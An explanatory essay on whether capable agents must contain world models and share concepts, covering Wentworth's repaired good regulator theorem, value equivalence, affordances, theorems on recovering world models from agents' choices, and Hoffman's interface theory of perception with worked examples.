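Agents can agree more often if they share a world where the same actions lead to the same results, but what they agree on may depend on how much they can remember. One of paulom's constructions works like a gate with two keypads, one with four buttons and one with five. Each day, one button on each pad opens the gate, and which button works on one pad doesn't depend on which works on the other. The four-button pad fails one time in a hundred, and the five-button pad never fails.

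People who can store only four different signals should remember the button for the four-button pad, which gets them through 99 per cent of the time. If they used their four signals for the five-button pad instead, they would get through only 80 per cent of the time. People who can store five signals should remember the button for the five-button pad. People with the same memory capacity should remember the same fact, wherever they are going. But the two groups remember unrelated facts, so a larger memory doesn't always add detail to the concepts of a smaller one.

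*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) attributes much of the agreement between minds to resource demands like these. Any mind that uses resources to compute has a reason to compress what it stores. Like Bosch and colleagues, the essay also expects agreement to depend on similar surroundings and senses, and it adds similar scale.

One commenter replies that the pressures to predict well and to save resources are close to universal, and that the hypothesis is no longer interesting if agents have to share much more than these. The gate example suggests that this argument needs at least one further condition. Everyone who uses the gate wants to get through and uses their memory as well as possible, but people with different amounts of memory still remember different things.

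In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth considers an agent that receives data about a system, decides what to store, and only later learns which of many "games" it has to play. He assumes the games are varied enough that any difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best move in at least one of them. If the agent plays as well as possible and stores no more than it needs to, its memory must distinguish two sets of data exactly when they imply different probabilities for the system's states.

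Suppose the steps of a staircase can have one of eight heights, and seven children each have a different climbing limit, one in each gap between adjacent heights. A helper sees the staircase in the morning but learns only in the afternoon which child is coming. Any two heights differ in which children can climb them, so the helper must remember the exact height, which takes three bits. A parent with one child needs to remember only whether that child can climb the stairs, which takes one bit. If the neighbours' children come too, that bit may not show whether they can climb the stairs, and someone will have to measure the step again.

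## Does an agent that acts well have to learn a model of the world?

Most agents make a long series of choices, and each one changes the situation they face next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Researchers usually assume that the world is always in one of a set of states, and that the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

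A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less.

### What an agent can forget

A hypothetical robot is in a house with four places: the foot of the front stairs, the foot of the back stairs, the landing and the cellar. It has two actions, up and down. Going up takes it from the foot of either staircase to the landing. Going down takes it from the foot of the front stairs to the cellar, but at the foot of the back stairs a locked door blocks the way down, so it stays where it is. Once it reaches the landing or the cellar, it never leaves. Each time step on the landing earns 1 point, and nothing else earns any.

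Bisimulation is a strict test of which states the robot may treat as one. Two states can merge if every action brings the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead from either state to each of the merged groups. The two staircases fail because going down leads to the cellar from only one of them. No other pair passes either, so all four states stay separate.

A coarser rule merges two states if the same action is best in both and has the same value. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Staying on the landing forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, and going up from the foot of either staircase is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Going down is worth less, 0 points at the front and 8.1 at the back. So the two staircases merge, and the robot still acts perfectly with three states instead of four, but it can no longer predict what would happen if it went down.

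Bisimulation keeps more distinctions between states, but which ones it keeps also depends on the reward. If the points are in the cellar instead, it merges the back stairs and the landing, because the robot can't reach the cellar from either. The two staircases now have different values, so a robot that had merged them would have to learn to tell them apart.

### Models that are right only about value

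An agent can also plan with a model that is wrong about what happens next, as long as the errors don't affect the values it calculates. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Many planning methods start from a guess *v* at the value of each state and improve it repeatedly. For a policy π, one update replaces *v*(*s*) with

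E[ *r* + γ*v*(*s*′) ]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, γ is the discount (0.9 for the robot), and the average is over the actions that π might choose and the states that might follow. A model is value equivalent to the world, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions *v*, if it gives the same updates as the world for all of them.

Suppose an action leads to room A half the time and to room C the other half, but never to room B. If *v* assigns 4, 6 and 8 points to rooms A, B and C, a model in which the action always leads to B gives the correct average, 6. The model always predicts the wrong room, but this is harmless if only the average of *v* matters. A second function that gives 1 point to B and nothing to the others exposes the error, since the true average is 0 and the model's is 1. Only the true probabilities give the correct average for both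 functions.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks in this way as one adds policies and functions, until only a perfect model remains. In a world with four states, two actions and known rewards, two policies and four functions are enough to rule out every other model if they are suitably independent. As with Blackwell's theorem, an agent can't discard any information if it must be prepared for every possible task.

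*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) qualifies the 2020 result, which allows any function *v*, including ones that aren't the value of any policy. If a model only has to give the correct value for each policy in a set, many different models can remain even when the set includes every possible policy, and planning with any of them gives an optimal policy. Suppose the wallpaper in the robot's house changes colour from day to day and has no effect on rewards. A model can be completely wrong about the wallpaper without reducing the robot's rewards. So an agent can master every policy for one reward without modelling everything.

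MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, is the main historical example. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves, without having to reconstruct the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, its training objective limits the model's error about the values of policies. They modified MuZero based on this result and got a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

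A more recent paper, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), points out that a world model's prediction is a function of the model's inputs, so a decision based on it can at best equal the best decision those inputs support. This is the data processing inequality again. However, the result compares decision rules that have the same information, not networks of the same size. Simulating the future might still help a small network find a good decision that it would otherwise miss.

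### Affordances as actions that do what they are meant to

Another way to save effort is to model only some actions. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, base a formal theory of affordances on this idea. They start with an intent, the result an action is meant to have, which they write as a probability distribution over next states. The action is afforded in a state if its actual results are close enough to the intended ones. They measure closeness by

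*d* = ½ Σ | *I*(*s*′) − *P*(*s*′) |

where *I* gives the intended probabilities, *P* the actual ones, and the sum runs over all next states. An affordance set contains every pair of a state and an action for which *d* is no more than a tolerance ε.

For example, a robot on a grid intends to move one square left, but its wheels slip one time in ten and leave it where it was. Here *d* = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the move is afforded at any tolerance of 0.1 or more. The move never works next to the left wall, so *d* is 1 there.

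This definition doesn't depend on rewards. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should be going to sleep. Gibson similarly held that a postbox affords posting letters even to people who have none. But he also counted harmful affordances, such as colliding with a glass door, which the formal theory includes only if someone lists colliding as an intent. In the 2020 paper, the researchers chose the intents in advance.

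An agent can plan as if every afforded action had exactly its intended result. If the intended and actual probabilities differ by a total of at most ε for each pair, its loss of value is at most

2εγ*R* / (1 − γ)²

where *R* is the largest reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, *R* = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is a loss of no more than 1.8 points out of a possible 10. It is a weak guarantee for such a small error, because the bound allows for mistakes at every step.

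Khetarpal and colleagues found that, in simulated square grids 7 to 25 squares wide, restricting the model to afforded actions made planning significantly faster, especially in grids more than 15 squares wide. When the agent had to learn the model from 25 to 200 short sequences of random actions, it planned best with an affordance set of intermediate size, because a larger set left too little data for each action and a smaller one excluded useful actions. With more data, larger sets worked better.

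They also trained models of movement in a box divided by a wall, using steps of at most 0.5 units, and then tested them on steps of 0.75. For a step towards the wall, the ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through. The restricted system first used a classifier to check whether the step could achieve any intent, and made no prediction because the classifier ruled the step out. For a step away from the wall, only one of five ordinary models predicted well, compared with all five restricted ones. The restricted models' task was easier, since they needed to learn only how far the agent moves when nothing is in the way.

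### Must a good regulator be a model?

An agent may therefore be able to act well with much less than a full model. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to contradict this, under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps uncertainty about the outcome as low as possible.

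Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulators always respond to the same state in the same way. If an optimal regulator gives two different responses to the same state, both must lead to the same outcome, so it would do just as well with only one of them. Conant and Ashby called the resulting mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

That is a very weak sense of "model". Someone who takes an umbrella every day arrives dry whatever the weather. Because the outcome never varies, "always take an umbrella" would count as a model of the weather, even though it prescribes the same action in rain and sunshine. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says the original paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to noisy outcomes and to regulators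 with imperfect knowledge of the system, but allowing for noise doesn't stop "always take an umbrella" from counting as a model.

Wentworth's repair avoids this problem because the agent decides what to remember before it learns its goal, like the helper who doesn't yet know which child is coming. The umbrella carrier knows the goal from the start, so can ignore the weather.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

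More recent theorems cover agents that do well but not perfectly. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it keeps making good decisions when they change in a wide enough variety of ways. A causal model includes what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a commuter can use a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella without knowing how barometers work. But if someone tampers with the needle, the commuter will keep making good decisions only if they know that the needle responds to air pressure and doesn't affect the rain.

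*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers new goals in an unchanging world. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. This is narrower than common usage, which also includes video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

Their world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The robot's house doesn't meet the last condition, because the robot can't leave the landing. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. One sequence might be reaching the foot of the stairs, going up, and being on the landing at the next step. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in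 its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

Someone who gives such an agent goals and watches its choices can estimate any transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method estimates probabilities from an agent's choices in a series of bets. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 per cent of its attempts to climb a ramp. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways: press the left button and then succeed at most *k* times in ten attempts, or press the right button and then succeed more than *k* times. The right button is better when *k* is 6, because the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, but the left is better when *k* is 7, because the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches buttons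 between 6 and 7, and the experimenter can infer that the robot's chance of success on each attempt is roughly 0.7. More attempts give a finer estimate but make the goal deeper, since each attempt adds two subgoals.

If an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, its choices can be used to estimate the probability of an event that happens half the time to within 0.075. An agent that achieves only 10 per cent of the best possible rate allows the same accuracy at depth 901. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. It can still be ignorant of rare events. If a step gives way one time in a hundred, the error bound for the first agent is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability being estimated, so its choices may not reveal whether the step ever gives way.

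Agents with only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every one-step goal, we can't derive useful limits on the transition probabilities from its choices. To reach the landing in one step, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to get there. Given two actions, it makes the same choice whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01.

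In a test of the method on a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents need a model of the world. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy. Their theorem is strong evidence against Brooks for agents that can do well at the goals it covers. But the goals in the proof are almost prediction questions. An agent that chooses correctly between "at most six successes" and "more than six" is in effect estimating a probability. An outfielder never has to make such a choice, so the theorem doesn't show that catching a ball requires a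 model of its flight.

The agents in the two results also need different kinds of knowledge. A transition model can predict tomorrow's air pressure and barometer reading from today's without showing which of the two affects the other on the same day. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to a changed world than to pursue new goals in the same one.

### What an agent with fewer goals must know

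Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. An agent that randomises must still learn about its world, though the model recovered from it is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle only choices between two sequences of subgoals, which greatly reduces the number of goals it must handle.

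In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the original assumption is too demanding for real agents. They prove that if an agent acts only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any fixed fraction of the best possible success rate, there is a goal deep enough that the agent falls below it. This happens because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that succeeds at a step 90 per cent of the time, when 99 per cent is possible, has less than 1 per cent of the best possible chance of succeeding fifty times in a row.

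Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on these goals, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if it is wrong about others. For instance, an agent that shops online may need to know exactly what happens when it logs in but very little about most other links on the page.

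At the other extreme, an agent may have only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much its policy reveals about the world. They assume that the observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities, treating all possible worlds as equally likely. If there are *n* states and *m* actions, learning the optimal policy for any reward that isn't the same everywhere provides exactly

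*n* log₂ *m* bits

For a world the size of the one in the 2025 experiment, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, which is the amount needed to list the best action for each state. A complete model of that world would have to specify 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 probabilities. An agent with one goal therefore has to contain some information about its world, but that information could be just the list of best actions.

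In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) connect these theorems to affordances. They prove that an agent that plans well with its afforded actions must contain a model of what those actions do, but needn't model anything else. Such a limited model can make search much faster. If a task takes five actions in the right order, an agent choosing blindly among ten actions needs 100,000 attempts on average, and one choosing among three needs 243. But if the three don't include an action the task requires, the agent will never succeed, so Khetarpal and colleagues also give it a small chance of trying the others.

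The experiments tested this with a large language model that had to plan how a simulated robot arm should move blocks together. With three blocks, a planner that considered every action found no reward within its budget of four simulations. A planner restricted to actions that the language model had first proposed as possible needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one. With seven blocks, the restricted planner scored 0.21 and the full one −0.84. In the three-block task, the restricted planner saved simulations but not calls to the language model, making 43 instead of 40. The experiments used only four random seeds.

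In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires an agent to do well only on average, rather than at every goal, and also covers agents that can't see the full state. To do well on average without seeing the full state, an agent has to remember any difference between past experiences that would change a confident bet. Nayebi stresses that this depends on the tasks, because no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

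If an agent bets correctly on whether an event will happen, we learn only whether the event's probability is above one half, since the agent would make the same bet at 0.6 and at 0.9. To estimate the probability itself, the experimenter has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

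These theorems usually assume that the agent is told its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out their task from experience. Such an agent's memory must contain any knowledge of the world that the earlier proofs derive from an agent's responses to different instructions. This brings these results closer to Wentworth's.

### States made of predicted results

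Nayebi's bets come from an older idea, the predictive state representation, which describes a situation entirely by what would happen if the agent acted in various ways. A test pairs a sequence of actions with a possible result, and the state is a list of the probabilities that certain tests would succeed. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains that the actions count as interventions, so the probabilities concern what would follow if the agent chose to act, rather than what tends to follow when it happens to act.

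Suppose the robot in the four-state house can sense only light and dark, and only the landing is light. Three tests are enough to distinguish all four places:

| Place | Go up: light? | Go down, then up: light at the end? | Go down: light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Front stairs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Back stairs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Landing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the robot thinks it is equally likely to be at the front or the back stairs, its state is (1, 0.5, 0). It can calculate the probability of any other test by multiplying each of these three numbers by a fixed weight, then adding the products and a constant. Researchers call a set of tests with this property a core set.

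The robot doesn't need a map of the house or names for the rooms. "The back stairs" is the situation in which it would reach light by going down and then up, but not by going down alone. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) describes such systems as having no hidden state. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) reports that one can rewrite any standard model with hidden states in this form, so these systems lose nothing by leaving hidden states out.

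The two accounts of concepts come closest mathematically here, because each entry in the table is both a prediction and a description of what the robot can bring about from where it is. Which places count as the same state also depends on the robot's body. If it can't climb, the only test left in the table is going down, and the cellar and both staircases become the same state. A robot that moves differently might have to distinguish places that this one treats as identical.

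*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats predictive states as a rule for merging histories. Two histories count as the same if they give the same predictions for the core tests. Unlike bisimulation, this rule doesn't use reward unless the agent observes it. But the core set isn't unique. Other sets of tests would distinguish the same four places equally well, so the mathematics gives no reason to treat "reachable by going up" as one of the robot's basic concepts.

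### From transitions to concepts

Richens and colleagues leave a similar gap, because they supply the list of states themselves. The experimenter asks about state 7 and state 12, and the recovered model gives the probability of getting from one to the other. It doesn't show whether the agent has a single representation of state 7 or groups it with others. One agent might plan with a stored map and another might look up each goal in an enormous table. If they make the same choices, the experimenter recovers the same model from both.

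Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that an agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They contrast their method with interpretability research, which looks for representations in a network's internal activity. Their method works without access to that activity. It reveals the real dynamics of the world, but not the terms in which the agent represents them.

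Nayebi's result about agreement between agents is more closely related to the question of concepts. If two agents both do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the confident bets require, their memories divide past experiences in exactly the same way. Each memory can be translated into the other, but only as a whole. For example, two agents that distinguish eight step heights might store them in completely different codes. A single digit in one code might record whether the step is low or high, while no single digit in the other means anything to a person.

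A recovered model would, however, include the limits of the agent's own abilities. Take the climber who can manage the seven step heights from 10 to 40 centimetres but not the eighth, 45. Because climbing is one of the actions in the model, the model gives this climber a probability of 1 of getting up each of the first seven steps and 0 for the last. It includes the height at which an infant would fail only if the infant is part of the climber's world. The climber could give all the right answers from eight separate entries, one for each height, without grouping the first seven as steps it can climb.

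## Do agents with different bodies and goals end up with the same concepts?

Two climbers who know the exact height of every step may still disagree about which steps count as climbable. Wentworth expects capable agents to share most of their concepts despite differences like this. His critics think agents share concepts only to the extent that their senses, goals and limitations are alike. Psychologists similarly disagree about whether natural selection favours animals that see the world as it is or those that see only what is good for them.

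### One molecule in a box of gas

In 2024 the alignment researcher Martín Soto questioned one of Wentworth's standard examples, that pressure, volume and temperature summarise a gas well. Soto suggested that this is perhaps only because people care about large-scale things. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would seem to have no use for pressure.

Wentworth replied that such a person would still have to predict the molecule's later position from earlier observations of the gas. Because the gas is chaotic, almost nothing in those observations helps except the large-scale quantities. Suppose each collision multiplies an error in the molecule's position by a hundred. An initial error of a millionth of a nanometre grows to a hundred nanometres after four collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second in ordinary air. That error is larger than the distance an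 air molecule usually travels between collisions. Measuring a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only three collisions.

Soto answered that knowing the pressure doesn't help either, because it gives no information about where the molecule is in the box. I think both were right, because a summary can be sufficient without being the smallest possible. Pressure, volume and temperature together contain everything useful about the molecule's later position, but so does the shape of the box on its own. This observer therefore needs fewer concepts than a physicist does, but doesn't replace them with different ones. Wentworth mentioned a more extreme case, someone who cares only about a late digit of the molecule's position. That person can't predict the digit better than chance, and so needs no summary.

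Wentworth answered that an observer can't track just anything, because its senses determine which states of the gas it can tell apart, and it can choose only which of those distinctions to discard. Soto pointed out that an observer with different senses would start from different distinctions and might keep different summaries. Wentworth agreed, and also accepted that the best summary could depend on which variable the observer wants to predict.

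So they agreed that natural summaries depend on the observer, and the open question was how much. Wentworth thinks the dependence is weak for generally intelligent agents. Like the agent in the repaired good regulator theorem, they may not learn their goals until late, so they have reason to gather information and build tools that would help with almost any goal. Such an agent learns many summaries in advance and can learn others when it needs them. Soto added that agents can extend their senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras, and that this should make their concepts more alike. Soto found the argument reasonable but wanted a quantitative version.

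### Two players on a grid

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) uses a game to isolate the effect of goals. The board is a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square it is on. After a million moves, the player gets its score and the board resets to a random pattern.

Suppose two players see the same board, have the same abilities and work under the same limits, but score points differently. The first earns a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. The second earns a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the central four-by-four block. With unlimited memory, either could store a separate instruction for each square. If they have to use short programs, the first will probably divide the board into top and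 bottom, and the second into rim and centre.

Knowing which half of the board a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim, because each half has 10 of the 20 rim squares and 8 of the 16 centre squares. If the halves player could distinguish only rim from centre, it would score 18 out of 36 whatever colours it chose, the same as its average if it left the board alone. If the rim player could distinguish only top from bottom, its best policy would be to paint everything white and score 20.

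Harwood argues that an agent's senses, surroundings and limits also affect which concepts it forms. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a tarantula won't form the concept "Bulgaria" however much information about the country it is exposed to. If supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis treat every such case as an exception, they risk reducing the hypothesis to the claim that identical agents have identical concepts.

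Wentworth agreed only that agents need to be in much the same environment. In Wentworth's view, they don't need similar senses, though the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. Humans can't see radio waves or ultraviolet, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Wentworth also held that agents don't need similar goals or limits, and said that finding that agents with different ones failed to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis.

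But he added that their goals must reward general-purpose capabilities, and that the agents must actually acquire them. Neither player meets this condition, since each has one narrow goal. In Wentworth's view, an environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent can use nearly all of them, while weaker agents use subsets, which overlap more when their senses and goals are alike. A very powerful agent could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data. Wentworth expects reasoning that is correct and needs little of either to use natural abstractions.

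The hypothesis is hard to test because whenever two agents have different concepts, a defender can say that at least one of them wasn't general enough. Ruling that out would require a measure of generality that doesn't depend on which concepts the agents have.

Another reply to Harwood puts both players on the same board. They now want these colours:

| Region | Squares | Halves player wants | Rim player wants |
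|---|---|---|---|
| Top rim | 10 | black | white |
| Top centre | 8 | black | black |
| Bottom rim | 10 | white | white |
| Bottom centre | 8 | white | black |

The two players conflict over 18 squares. The halves player will find that black squares on the top rim keep turning white, which it can't predict from its own categories. To do so, it has to learn to distinguish rim from centre, even though its payoffs haven't changed. So agents with different goals can come to share categories because each is part of the other's environment.

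The reply works, but it also confirms part of Harwood's argument. The halves player learns about the rim because the rim player, who cares about it, is interfering with the halves player's squares. If the rim player left, the distinction would again be no more useful to the halves player than any other. The halves player also uses the category only to predict the rim player, and still chooses its own colours by halves.

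### Perception tuned to payoffs

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that evolution gives animals a useful picture of the world but not an accurate one. In *The interface theory of perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon helps people use the computer, but its colour and position don't resemble anything in the machine's memory. Hoffman and his colleagues think objects, and even space and time, may be icons of this kind.

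Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the theory with a frog whose eggs hatch best in moderately salty water. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, and that laying eggs at each level, from the freshest to the saltiest, pays

0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

The frog sees every pool as either red or green. Given two pools with different levels of salt, it chooses the better colour, or picks at random if the colours match. If it sees the five middle levels as green and both extremes as red, it averages 13.9 points. If its colours follow the order of saltiness, with a single cutoff between red and green, it can average at most 12.0. The first way of seeing scores higher even though the frog can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest.

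Hoffman and colleagues simulated contests of this kind, in which agents perceived a resource that was best in medium amounts. Agents whose perception was tuned to payoffs routinely drove to extinction those whose perception tracked the amount of the resource. Agents that perceived the amount had a chance only when more was always better, or always worse. Hoffman and colleagues argue that such cases are rare, because living bodies need moderate amounts of things like water. Hoffman and Singh (2012) add that payoffs depend on the world, the organism, its current state and the action it takes.

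A later theorem, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), compares two ways of using perception. A "truth" strategy estimates the state of the world and acts on the estimate, while a "fitness" strategy directly chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. According to the theorem, the fitness strategy does consistently better if perception works by inferring the state of the world.

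Suppose 60 per cent of the red mushrooms in a wood are edible and the rest are poisonous. Eating an edible one gains an animal 1 point, and eating a poisonous one loses it 10. An animal that acts only on the most likely state will eat every red mushroom and lose an average of 3.4 points on each. An animal that goes by the average payoff will leave them alone. The first animal does badly because it ignores the 40 per cent chance of poison, not because it cares about the truth. If it kept track of both probabilities, it could calculate the same average and would leave the mushrooms alone too. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it gives little reason not to represent the world.

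Hoffman and colleagues also argue that Gibson "got evolution wrong" by supposing that animals accurately perceive what matters to them. Wilson (2021), in *Interface Theory vs Gibson*, replies that Hoffman's group wrongly describes the world in terms of physics, when Gibson claimed that animals perceive affordances. The losing agents in the group's simulations track the amount of a resource. Wilson predicts that agents that accurately tracked affordances would survive the same contests, but Hoffman and colleagues had not tested this.

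Another argument uses the Invention of Symmetry theorem, which shows that the world need not have the structure an observer perceives in it, however regular that structure is. Wilson answers that the theorem applies only to structure that a mind invents by inference. On Gibson's view, physical laws structure light and sound, and the animal detects that structure.

Wilson's defence may save Gibson's realism, but it does little to support the claim that different agents share concepts. A frog that perceives where its eggs can hatch will group the pools in much the same way as a frog with an interface tuned to hatching, and a species with different eggs will group them differently. Wilson also moves too quickly from affordances to payoffs, since the payoff from drinking, unlike the affordance, changes with the animal's thirst.

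### One pair of eyes, many goals

Berke and colleagues objected instead that animals use the same eyes for many purposes, such as finding food and avoiding predators. If the frog also feeds on larvae that live in fresh water, it will do badly unless it can tell very fresh pools from very salty ones.

Berke and colleagues tested this by adding goals to a simulation based on the earlier ones. Each run began with 1,000 agents, which saw each of eleven levels of a resource as either red or green. These colours were randomly assigned at the start. An agent made 100 choices in its lifetime and always knew which goal applied, but it had to use the same colours for every goal. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, whose colours occasionally mutated. Berke and colleagues called a colouring "veridical", or true to the world, if a single cutoff separated the red levels from the green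 ones.

After 1,500 generations, veridical colourings were the most common kind in 8 per cent of runs with one goal, 12 per cent with five, most runs with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. The variety of goals mattered as well as their number. With only two goals, veridical colourings were the most common in about a tenth of runs when the goals' payoffs were nearly identical, in 91 per cent when the payoffs overlapped by about half, and in every run when they overlapped by about a tenth.

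Two invented goals show why. Feeding is worth 2, 10, 20, 10, 4 and 1 points at levels 1 to 6 and nothing above that, while laying eggs is worth the same amounts in reverse, with its peak at level 9. If the frog meets pairs of pools as before, the best colouring for feeding alone makes levels 2 to 4 green and everything else red. A frog that sees those colours averages 12.5 points for the two tasks together, compared with 13.1 for a frog with a single cutoff between levels 5 and 6.

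The cutoff does well because it separates the levels where feeding is better than laying eggs from the levels where laying eggs is better. If the best level for eggs were 6 instead of 9, the best cutoff would move down to between levels 4 and 5. So the frog's colours follow the real order of saltiness, but its goals determine where one colour ends and the other begins.

Two colours can carry at most one bit of information about the eleven levels, and fully distinguishing the levels takes about 3.5 bits, so the conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is" is too strong. The simulated agents did agree on a boundary when they had 2,000 goals, with 82 per cent dividing the levels into groups of five and six. But the experimenters had drawn the goals at random from the whole range, which favours a boundary near the middle. Agents whose goals clustered at one end would probably have settled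 on a different boundary.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a more exact account of what changing goals favour. Let *f*(*x*) be the payoff in state *x* for a given goal. The difference between two states *x* and *y*, averaged over all the agent's goals, is

*d*² = E[ ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) )² ]

The agent can treat the two states as the same without estimating any payoff less accurately exactly when *d*² is zero. An agent with enough capacity therefore does best by keeping every distinction that matters to at least one of its goals, and gains nothing by keeping any others. Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality" and presents it as a partial formalisation of von Uexküll's Umwelt. Adding goals can increase the number of distinctions the agent needs but never reduce it.

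The theory allows for both accurate perception and interfaces. An agent with one goal can merge all states that have the same payoff, as Hoffman's agents do, while an agent with enough varied goals has to distinguish every state. There is no fixed number of goals at which an agent has to start distinguishing them all. In simulations with 50 goals per generation and enough capacity to distinguish all eleven states, about 65 per cent of agents came to do so when the goals were of the most varied kind, but almost none did with four other kinds of goal.

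Those four populations made smaller errors on average than the population that distinguished most states, because the states they confused had nearly equal payoffs. With eleven equally likely states, merging two whose payoffs typically differ by 2 points adds only 0.18 to the average squared error, compared with 18 if they differ by 20 points. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent makes the same distinctions as other agents.

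### How far generality goes

Wentworth and Berke's group both argue that agents with many goals have reason to represent more of the world, but they assume different constraints. Wentworth's agent has to store information before it knows its goal, while Berke's simulated frog knows its goal but can't change how it sees.

Berke and colleagues say that their argument depends on perception not changing to suit each goal. If an animal could see the world differently for each goal, it could have a separate interface for each. They point out that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have just measured them, though they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals can affect perception. Concepts are surely more flexible than colours, since a person can think of a stick as firewood and, a moment later, as a weapon. The simulations therefore better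 support the claim that the senses should supply general-purpose information than the claim that people will group that information in the same way.

This flexibility is also a problem for Wentworth. An agent that can learn any concept when it needs it has less reason to learn it in advance, so the more easily general agents learn, the less their concepts have to match at any given moment.

Harwood's grid can test how generality affects categories when the environment has little structure. Suppose a player may have to produce any pattern of black and white squares, and must store its categories before it learns which pattern to produce. It can put two squares in one category only if every likely pattern gives them the same colour. A random pattern gives different colours to about half of all pairs of squares. The 36 squares form 630 pairs, so after sixteen random patterns the chance that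 even one pair has matched every time is less than 1 per cent. The player then has to treat each square individually.

Two general players would therefore agree, because both would drop halves and rims as basic categories and keep each square's row and column. Similarly, Blackwell's theorem implies that a summary that serves every possible goal must keep everything. Wentworth could fairly object that the squares on this board don't influence one another, so no information travels far across it for the players to converge on. In a gas, chaos removes most of the detail before anyone can use it, so general agents can agree on a summary much smaller than the full state.

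Keeping distinctions also takes resources. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) argue that an interface can reduce the information, time and energy an animal needs. Berke and colleagues assumed that all colourings require the same resources, though they suspect that a single cutoff would take fewer to build than several. An animal with limited capacity has to keep the distinctions that matter most often or matter most when they arise, and these depend on how it lives.

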